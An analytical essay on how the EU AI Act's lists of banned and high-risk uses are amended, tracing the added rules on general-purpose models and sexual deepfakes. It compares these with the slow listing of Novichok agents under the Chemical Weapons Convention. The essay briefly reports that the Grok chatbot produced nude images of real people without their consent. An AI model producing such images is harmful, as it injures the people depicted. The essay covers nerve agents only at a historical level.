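# Forecasting which AI capabilities will need new legal categories

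## How AI laws use lists, and who can change them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly define what they cover by listing particular uses or practices and attaching duties to them, leaving anything unlisted alone. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, works largely this way. Each entry creates a legal category, meaning a class of systems, models, developers or activities that carries duties. AI capabilities tend to change faster than legislators rewrite lists, so someone has to judge in advance which new capabilities will do harm outside the existing categories. The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review the main lists every year.

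Annex III of the EU AI Act lists software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants as a high-risk use. Point 4(a) covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The company that sells such a tool, which the Act calls the provider, must run a risk management process, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

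Software that reads and ranks rental applications for a landlord may run on much the same model, and a bad score can keep someone from getting a home. Annex III has no entry for tenant screening. Point 5(b) covers the tool if it estimates creditworthiness, but if it ranks people on other grounds, its provider probably owes none of the duties above. Respondents to a 2025 consultation pointed out this gap, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) marked the area for further monitoring.

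### What is on the lists

Article 5 bans practices outright. It began with eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crime from profiling alone
- building face databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
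- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

Since 2 December 2026, two more bans have applied, one on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry duties. It groups 25 specific use cases, such as CV screening, under eight area headings: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The headings are much broader than the use cases under them. For example, "critical infrastructure" has one use case, which covers only safety components.

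Nearly all of these use cases depend on what a system is "intended to be used" for, and Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two tools with identical abilities can therefore land on different sides of the line because their makers describe them differently. Providers also have a way out. Under Article 6(3) a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. The exit closes for any system that profiles people, which most CV-ranking tools presumably do. (AI built into regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices can also be high-risk, through a separate list of product safety laws in Annex I.)

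Article 50 is a short list of transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

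The rules for general-purpose AI models work differently, because a list of uses is a poor fit for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on such models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 51 puts the most capable ones in a category of models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

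The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use), and its reach among business and private users. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft or attack. The designation and the duties apply regardless of how the model is used. The category is a class definition, a rule that covers every item with a stated feature, whether or not the item is named.

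The Act imposes almost no duties in relation to an AI system that meets none of these descriptions, though data protection, consumer and other laws still apply to it.

### Who can change them

The EU has two ways to change the lists in its AI law. Full legislation needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. A delegated act lets the Commission change parts of an EU law without that procedure. The act enters into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

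| List | How it changes | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Full legislation | Yearly |
| High-risk use cases (Annex III) | Delegated act, within limits | Yearly |
| High-risk area headings (Annex III) | Full legislation | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Full legislation | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Systemic-risk threshold and criteria (Article 51, Annex XIII) | Delegated act; a Commission decision for a single model | None of its own; general evaluation of the Act by 2 August 2029 |

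Article 7 allows a high-risk use to be added to the list only if two conditions hold. The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already on the list. Another kind of risk, such as a risk to financial stability, is not enough on its own.

Article 7 gives the European Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks. They include how widely people use the system or are likely to, how autonomously it acts and whether a human can override it, what harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, how reversible the outcome is, what benefits it brings, and how far existing EU law deals with the problem. The article sets no formula for weighing them, and the Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them.

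The Commission can also remove a use by delegated act, but only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition may be hard to meet for any use whose listing did some good, so an entry that later proves unnecessary could be difficult to remove.

*Article 112*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, sets the review schedule. It requires the Commission to assess the lists, report its findings and propose amendments "if necessary", but it does not require any change to the lists. The Commission must review some parts yearly and others only every four years. It left the area headings out of its first annual review, in May 2026, because it does not have to examine them until 2028.

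The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, so earlier descriptions of these powers need checking against it. The powers are substantively the same, as the regulation left Articles 7, 51, 52 and 112 and Annexes III and XIII unchanged. It restated the general terms for delegated acts and added two powers, neither of which concerns the lists above. It also added the two new bans in Article 5, which were therefore made by full legislation.

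Three of its other changes do matter to anyone forecasting gaps.

The regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a use added before then would carry no high-risk duties until that date. It also postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and the text leaves unclear whether the Commission could use its Article 7 power sooner. But under Article 97 the power runs from August 2024, and the Commission wrote in its May 2026 report that monitoring and revision of the rules apply even before the high-risk rules do.

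The regulation also rewrote the definition of "safety component" to keep systems that serve only convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk class. Annex III uses that term in its critical infrastructure entry, so the entry probably covers less than before, although its wording is the same. Changes to definitions, and the Commission's guidelines on classification, can change what a list covers without an amendment to the list itself.

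The term "Agentic AI" now appears in the Act, in a new Annex XIV. The annex lists codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to check, and it places no duties on those who build or use AI agents.

### Three kinds of gap

A coverage gap exists when no existing category attaches adequate duties to a harmful capability or use. The AI Act has three kinds of gap, which differ in who can close them.

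The mildest case is an unlisted use that fits under an existing heading. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. It leaves out motor, home and disability insurance, which respondents to the European Commission's consultation complained about. The heading, access to essential services, is arguably wide enough for at least some of these, and the Commission could add them by delegated act if it found their risk equivalent to that of the listed kinds. Similarly, the Commission found that a significant number of reported incidents of political disinformation fit the theme of the heading on democratic processes but do not clearly match either of its two listed uses.

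The Commission can use its delegated power to add a use only under an existing heading. Chatbots that people use for emotional support may not fit one. Medical device law applies to those their makers market as treatments, and the worst manipulative designs may fall under Article 5. The Commission concluded that most of the others fit none of the listed use cases. It did not say whether they could fit under a heading, but none of the eight deals with mental health, companionship or advice, and they would be hard to place under "essential private services". If no heading fits, the Commission cannot add the use, however harmful it is, and would have to propose legislation.

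The hardest gap to close arises when the law regulates the wrong object. Annex III attaches duties to uses, but the danger may lie in a model whatever its use, in a developer's conduct, or in something a company does internally and never sells. For example, a laboratory might use an AI system to design and train its successor. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems built solely for scientific research. Lawyers could dispute how far these exclusions extend, since "putting into service" includes a provider's own use within the Union, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that stem from development. But adding a line or a heading to Annex III would not cover the activity, because both depend on a system having an intended use in some sector. Legislators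 would have to write a different kind of category, as they did when they added general-purpose models to a draft built around uses.

The kinds can be hard to tell apart at first. A persuasive chatbot might look like an unlisted use when a campaign deploys it, a missing heading when lonely people use it as a companion, and a problem of the wrong object if the persuasiveness comes from the underlying model and so appears in every product built on it. Somebody who misjudges the kind will also misjudge the lead time, the time from deciding to create a category to the day its duties apply.

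### Why gaps are hard to close in time

Two ideas from the study of technology regulation explain much of the difficulty. The first is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, author of *The Social Control of Technology*. As Ojanen (2025) summarises it in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then regulating it is difficult. Regulators have the power to steer a technology early on but don't yet know how, and by the time they do, firms and users have come to depend on it.

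The pacing problem is that technology changes continuously and law changes in steps, so the law falls behind even when everybody agrees on what it should say. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules show that this can happen without any surprise in the technology. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the duties on Annex III uses will start more than six years later. The latest postponement happened partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of the standards appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

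Faster procedures, such as delegated acts, help with pacing but do little about Collingridge's dilemma, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Ojanen lists four ways in which technological change strains the law: it creates a need for new rules, makes it uncertain how old rules classify new things, leaves rules covering too much or too little, and makes some rules obsolete. An enumerated list is especially prone to covering too little, because omitting a new use has legal effect from the first day. More general rules might do better, but they bring uncertainty of their own.

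Forecasts matter under Article 7 because its criteria cover likely harm as well as harm already done. They include the extent to which a system "is likely to be used", the potential extent of harm, and "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm. The Commission could therefore list a use before the damage is widespread, if there is good evidence that it is coming. In its May 2026 report, the Commission set a higher bar than that wording seems to require. It wrote that the threshold is "not merely technological novelty or public concern" but a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and in several cases it cited the scarcity of empirical evidence or recorded incidents as a reason to wait. This is a defensible way to avoid burdening harmless products, but it also means that, for now, the Commission tends to act on the late side of Collingridge's dilemma, when the evidence is good but the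 product is already widely used.

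## What had to be added to the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act has twice gained a category that the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 lacked. Legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models in 2023, while still negotiating the Act, and a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes in July 2026, two years after it became law. An early version of each technology was already available when the Commission published its proposal, so the hard part was judging how many people would use it and for what, not predicting an unknown capability.

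### General-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Ten months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write code. A model like that has no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for it.

National governments noticed the problem before the public did. In late November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council, circulated a text with a new article on "general purpose AI systems". It described them as systems that perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and a recital said they should not be considered to have an intended purpose. Selling or using one would not, by itself, bring it under the Act. A company that adapted one to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, would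 become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

The first legal text on general-purpose AI was an exemption. People who worked on AI policy objected as soon as it circulated. One objection was that companies could avoid assessment for the systems that needed it most. Another was that a firm building a recruitment tool on somebody else's model cannot document training data it has never seen, so the model's developer has to do at least part of the assessment. One critic pointed out that people might use language models as personal chatbots, even as therapists, and that the draft would not require the developer to warn them. The Commission marked that use for monitoring in May 2026, four and a half years later.

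The exemption also had defenders, some of whom thought that rules written for high-risk products would fit general systems badly and that it was better to wait for good rules than to adopt poor ones.

The Council changed course in 2022. In May, the French presidency proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. The Council's final position kept that idea but would have given the Commission 18 months after the Act's entry into force to specify how the requirements applied. Providers could have avoided the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. The member states' ambassadors agreed this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December.

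By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, and describes the European Parliament's position of June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. The draft defined "foundation models" and required their developers to identify risks, test more thoroughly and document more, starting early in development and whatever the final application.

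| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No rules |
| November 2021 | Council, Slovenian presidency | Exempt unless somebody gives it a high-risk purpose |
| May 2022 | Council, French presidency | Some high-risk requirements if it could have high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council position | Similar, with the content left to a later Commission act |
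| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties on developers of foundation models, whatever the use |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Duties on all general-purpose models, and more on those with systemic risk |

Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted Parliament's approach in the autumn of 2023. Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Every provider of such a model must document it and pass information to the companies that build on it. This requirement answers the practical objection raised in 2021.

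Some credit belongs to people who warned before ChatGPT that the intended-purpose test would fail for general systems and that responsibility would have to be divided along the supply chain. But the Council's 2022 texts still depended on high-risk uses. Duties that attach to a model regardless of use entered the legislative texts only in 2023, as did the systemic-risk category and the compute threshold. I don't think the early warnings were ignored, since officials acted on them within months, but they first wrote an exemption and then a promise of later rules.

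Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive governance, partly because its broad definitions should fit systems that nobody has built yet. The definition of a general-purpose model is broad enough for that, but "proactive" overstates how early the rules for these models came. Negotiators agreed on them a year after the release of ChatGPT and more than three years after that of GPT-3.

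### The compute threshold

The negotiators also needed a way to decide which models posed systemic risk, and they settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Act does not explain why they chose this figure instead of another, such as the 10^26 that the United States had used in an October 2023 executive order.

The purpose of the 10^25 threshold is clearer than how it was derived. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models. By the estimate it cites, training a model of that size then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, counts the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra among the early models above the threshold. So 10^25 probably did separate a few leading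 models from the rest at the time of the deal.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by April 2025, two of them with more than 10^26. Extrapolating from past trends, it forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate from the April 2025 figure to that median, there would be roughly 65 in December 2026.

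All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI has to infer which models qualify partly from benchmark scores, by looking for models that perform as well as those known to exceed 10^25. The number of models whose providers have legal duties also differs from the number above the threshold, because some models never reach the EU market and a provider may argue that its model is an exception.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption has become odd now that thirty models exceed the threshold. They cannot all be the most advanced, especially when some developers are using ten times as much compute. Epoch AI concluded that rules based on training compute must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the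 threshold over time.

The drafters anticipated that the Act's compute threshold might need to change, and they allowed the European Commission to amend it through delegated acts. The Commission has mentioned adjusting the value or adding new thresholds as options. Each change requires a new decision because the Act, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, has no formula for updating the threshold automatically. The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

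By July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Industry lobbyists wanted 10^26. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, had different motives but also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

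The Commission planned to brief member states on the matter on 18 September 2025. In early February 2026 it put a review of the threshold on its list of priorities for the year and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex. The Commission would need those criteria to judge models by their capabilities, so it had chosen to review the threshold before working on an alternative to it.

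By April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it in the following months. The Digital Omnibus, in July, left it unchanged. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No delegated act seems to have changed the threshold as of early December 2026, some 16 months after the French and German requests became public.

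The Commission has reasons to hesitate over raising the threshold. Companies plan training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply, a higher threshold would remove models from the category that may still be dangerous, and shrinking a category just as enforcement begins would be awkward. But the delay also shows that delegated acts can stall before the formal procedure begins. The Commission has not decided to start that procedure, which could have fitted comfortably into the time that has passed even if Parliament or the Council had used the full six months for objections.

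An outdated list of uses covers too little, while an outdated compute threshold covers too many models because ordinary ones come to exceed it. Covering too many is safer for anyone worried about missed dangers, but the Commission must then spread its attention over more models, many of them well behind the leaders.

### Sexual deepfakes

In June 2019, 22 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, an anonymous developer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nude images of them. The developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies continued to circulate.

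The proposal covered deepfakes with an early version of the disclosure duty now in Article 50. The drafters saw deepfakes as a problem of deception that puts the viewer at risk. But a label does very little for a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude image of her, since everyone involved may know it is fake.

None of the eight original bans covered sexual deepfakes either. The Commission examined the two closest, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, in its first annual review. It concluded that neither applied, because the systems "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". Both bans protect people whose behaviour an AI system distorts, but a person shown in a sexual deepfake may never have interacted with the system.

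By the summer of 2025 the Commission had most of the evidence behind that conclusion. Its review drew on 3,791 incidents recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Among incidents that resembled banned practices, the Commission singled out sexual deepfakes, including some of minors, and AI-assisted fraud, which the existing bans may cover if the financial harm is significant. Several respondents to a public consultation that closed in July 2025 also complained about AI-generated nude images.

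When the Commission consulted the member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to amend the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They reasonably explained that the bans had applied for only three months, that nobody was enforcing them yet, and that there was little practical experience to go on. But experience with the existing bans could not have revealed much about a practice those bans did not cover.

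The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its review, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Digital Omnibus it proposed in November contained no ban on sexual deepfakes.

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which is built into the social network X, caused an international outcry by producing nude images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers and governments began pushing for an explicit ban. Bertuzzi reported on 11 March that the Commission had confirmed, in a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the current bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Although most governments had seen nothing to change ten months earlier, the Council added a ban on certain deepfakes to its position on the omnibus, as heise online's *Omnibus AI Act* describes.

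Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. "For the first time, EU legislation explicitly bans nudifier applications," Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, told AFP (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission's review, published on 20 May, noted "a potential regulatory gap" that the legislators had already agreed to close.

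The annual review correctly identified the problem but had no visible effect on the outcome. If the Commission had published it on time, the finding would have been available about five months before the scandal. That might not have changed anything, because the Commission already had the consultation responses when it left the ban out of its November proposal.

The new regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The bans have applied since 2 December. Unlike most of the high-risk list, the bans do not rely only on the provider's declared purpose. A ban limited to declared purposes would catch apps sold as nudifiers but miss Grok, a general chatbot.

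The legislators therefore banned the sale of such systems in two cases. A provider breaks the law if making this material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the law if the system's design, training or features make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so the standard should rise as safeguards improve.

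The ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it does not stop companies from developing the ability to make such images. It applies to a general-purpose system only if users can make the images without "significant technical modification". The ban may therefore not cover a developer who releases an open model that users must first retrain, but it does cover a business that retrains the model and uses it for this purpose. The Act does not treat personal, non-professional users as deployers, so criminal law has to deal with most private individuals who make such images at home.

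A recital justifies the amendment by "technological and societal developments since the adoption" of the Act, including the widespread use of these systems. Their use had spread, as image generators had become far better and far easier to find since 2019, and Grok had made one available to a huge audience. But the practice was already five years old when the Act passed. Someone asking in 2021 which harmful uses of AI already existed on a small scale and would get worse if they became easier would have had a good chance of naming this one.

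EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the legislators for adding the new bans "in a very rushed way" and the Commission for offering neither a robust impact assessment nor a public-interest consultation on the omnibus. The bans have applied for only a few days, so it is not yet clear how well the test of reasonable safeguards works.

### How long each step took

The intervals below are in months, rounded. The starting points are the first Council text on general-purpose AI and the release of DeepNude.

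| Step | General-purpose AI | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | November 2021 | June 2019 |
| From warning to trigger event | 12 (ChatGPT, November 2022) | 79 (Grok, January 2026) |
| From trigger event to political deal | 12 | 4 |
| From deal to entry into force | 8 | 3 |
| From entry into force to application | 12 | 4 |
| Total from trigger event to application | 32 | 11 |
| Total from first warning to application | 44 | 90 |

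The first interval, from warning to trigger event, depends heavily on what counts as a warning. For general-purpose AI, it grows from 12 months to 29 if the warning is the release of GPT-3 in June 2020. For deepfakes, it shrinks from 79 months to 6 if the warning is the close of the Commission's consultation in July 2025. The intervals after the trigger event are firmer, so they are better for estimating lead time. For general-purpose AI, one might add 12 months to that later interval, because the Commission could not enforce the rules during their first year.

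Once legislators decided to act, sexual deepfakes were easier to regulate than general-purpose AI. The harm was plain, the banned practice was narrow, and hardly anybody wanted to defend it in public. General-purpose AI involved an entire industry, some of it European, and governments disagreed about whether to regulate the models at all.

Both additions were also lucky in their timing, because a suitable bill was already under negotiation when the trigger event occurred. ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still a draft. The Grok scandal broke two months after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, so legislators could attach a ban to a bill they already wanted to adopt before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

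Without an open bill, the Commission would have had to draft a proposal and take it through both institutions from the beginning. The omnibus took 8 months from proposal to entry into force, under a hard deadline, while the AI Act took 39. A forecaster who uses the 4 months between the Grok scandal and the deal to estimate how quickly the EU can add a category will probably be too optimistic, unless another amending bill is open at the time.

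## Chemical weapons schedules and the general ban behind them

The AI Act is too new to show how a legal list ages over decades, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 member states. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, did not change for the first 23 years. During that time, a group of nerve agents missing from the schedules went from being a state secret to being the subject of a book, and one of them later killed a woman in England.

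Unlike the lists in the AI Act, the schedules do not decide what the law forbids.

### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

Article II of the Convention covers any chemical, whatever its origin or method of production, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The article describes the schedules as listing chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures". *The science of chemical weapons* (2024) reproduces both passages.

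Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion and is unrelated to general-purpose AI. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on the disarmament blog The Trench, prohibition is the treaty's default, so the ban also covers chemicals that nobody has developed yet.

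The three schedules, which are narrower than the general ban, determine what states must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, and which sites its inspectors routinely visit. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as the list for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have substantial peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 is for those that industry uses widely.

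Schedule 1 carries the heaviest duties. A state that works with these chemicals must give the OPCW the location and a technical description of each facility, report every year on past and planned activities, notify it of transfers to other members, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine do not have to be declared.

This system does not cover unlisted chemicals. Using one as a weapon or stockpiling it for that purpose is still a violation, but routine declarations and inspections are unlikely to reveal it.

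Some entries in the schedules name a single chemical, and others define a class of chemicals by a shared structure.

Changing a schedule is easier than amending the treaty, but only a member state can start the process. The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 states, makes a recommendation. The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the annual conference of all members decides. New entries take effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members.

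### Chlorine

Chlorine was the first chemical weapon used on a large scale, at Ypres in April 1915. It is also an industrial chemical used to treat drinking water, and none of the schedules lists it.

In 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed the use of chlorine as a weapon against villages in northern Syria, according to Arms Control Law's *OPCW Confirms the Use of Chlorine as a Weapon in Syria* (2014). Syria had joined the Convention the year before, and chlorine's absence from the schedules did not make its use as a weapon legal. According to a United Nations press release of March 2015, the Security Council noted that any use of a toxic chemical "such as chlorine" as a weapon by Syria would violate the Convention. It repeated the point that August in *Resolution 2235 (2015)*.

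Enforcing the ban was much harder. The Convention does not explicitly provide for the fact-finding mission, which was improvised, or for the team that member states created in June 2018 to identify the perpetrators. McLeish reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that Russia called the decision to create the team illegitimate and that Syria refused its coordinator a visa. Adding chlorine to a schedule would probably not have helped much, since declarations from water companies would do little to identify who dropped a gas cylinder from a helicopter.

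### The Novichok agents

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents. Former Soviet chemical weapons scientists say they developed the agents from the 1970s onwards in a programme called Foliant. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing them.

Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme, disclosed its existence in the Moscow press in 1992. He published chemical structures only in 2009, in his book *State Secrets*. Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz write that these governments did not try to add the agents to the schedules because they feared exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agent that others might want. The Convention therefore opened for signature in 1993 without the agents in its schedules.

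In 2011 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, considered Novichok agents and found nothing it could confirm. Several accounts were in print by then, but the published structures were inconsistent and nobody had released toxicity data that others could check, according to Kelle's 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Kelle was an OPCW policy officer during most of the events he describes.

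On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. In April, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. At the end of June two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same chemical, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

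Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules in early April 2018, and Russia suggested that the director-general draft a change. Neither filed the formal proposal that the procedure requires from a member state. In May the director-general asked the advisers and the member states for information on new nerve agents. In their reply, the advisers recommended considering new entries.

Two rival proposals followed. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of Novichok agents. Kelle puts the number of possible molecules that their wording covers at about 300 billion, even without counting some variants. Russia's proposal, filed on 30 November, had five groups:

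- two much smaller selections from the same two families, seven chemicals in all
- one further Novichok agent
- two families of carbamates, a chemically different type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons
- a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks

Russia complained that the joint proposal was broad enough to cover substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two chemical families might still be incomplete. Its own proposal would have applied the new duties to only a handful of substances in those families and added compounds from an American programme.

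The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the recommendation and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The new entries, which were the first change to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

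If nobody had objected, the January recommendation would have become final in April 2019 and taken effect around October. The objections delayed it by about eight months but also kept Russia's proposal under consideration.

### Where the years went

| Starting point | Date | Time until the entries took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet development begins | 1970s | 40 to 50 years |
| Convention takes effect without the agents | April 1997 | 23 years |
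| Mirzayanov publishes structures | 2009 | 11 years |
| OPCW advisers find nothing to confirm | 2011 | 9 years |
| Salisbury attack | March 2018 | 27 months |
| First formal proposal | October 2018 | 20 months |

The OPCW took 27 months to act after the Salisbury attack, compared with the EU's 11 months for sexual deepfakes and 32 for general-purpose AI. That was a respectable pace for a body of 193 states, one of which was accused of the attack. Most of the delay came before anyone made a proposal.

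That delay was only partly due to ignorance. Some governments knew about the agents before the Convention opened for signature but kept quiet to protect their sources and avoid spreading the knowledge. The advisers in The Hague lacked evidence largely because those who had it did not share it.

The argument against publicity weakened in 2009, once anyone could buy a book containing the structures. It still had some force because the published accounts contradicted one another, and an official listing would have shown readers which to believe. Governments may also have seen little urgency without a confirmed attack. The Salisbury attack changed that, because the agent had now been used and the OPCW's laboratories had analysed it.

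A regulator that waits for public, verifiable evidence will act late whenever the best-informed parties have reasons to stay silent. The European Commission's standard of evidence for listing new AI uses has the same weakness, because developers hold much of the evidence about what their new models can do.

The delay also gave members time to avoid declaring facilities. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, members do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany institute, where Soviet chemists had reportedly developed the Novichoks. Russia said it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, but completing the demolition before the entries took effect in June 2020 would also have spared it from declaring the site.

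### What the new entries left out

In April 2020, two months before the entries took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz identified gaps in them. One entry named a single Novichok agent when, in their view, it should have covered that agent's whole family. The entries omitted another family that Mirzayanov had described. They also left out many known carbamate nerve agents outside the two listed carbamate families, some of them allegedly as potent as VX, one of the deadliest agents in the original schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz warned that such omissions could allow states to develop close relatives of listed agents.

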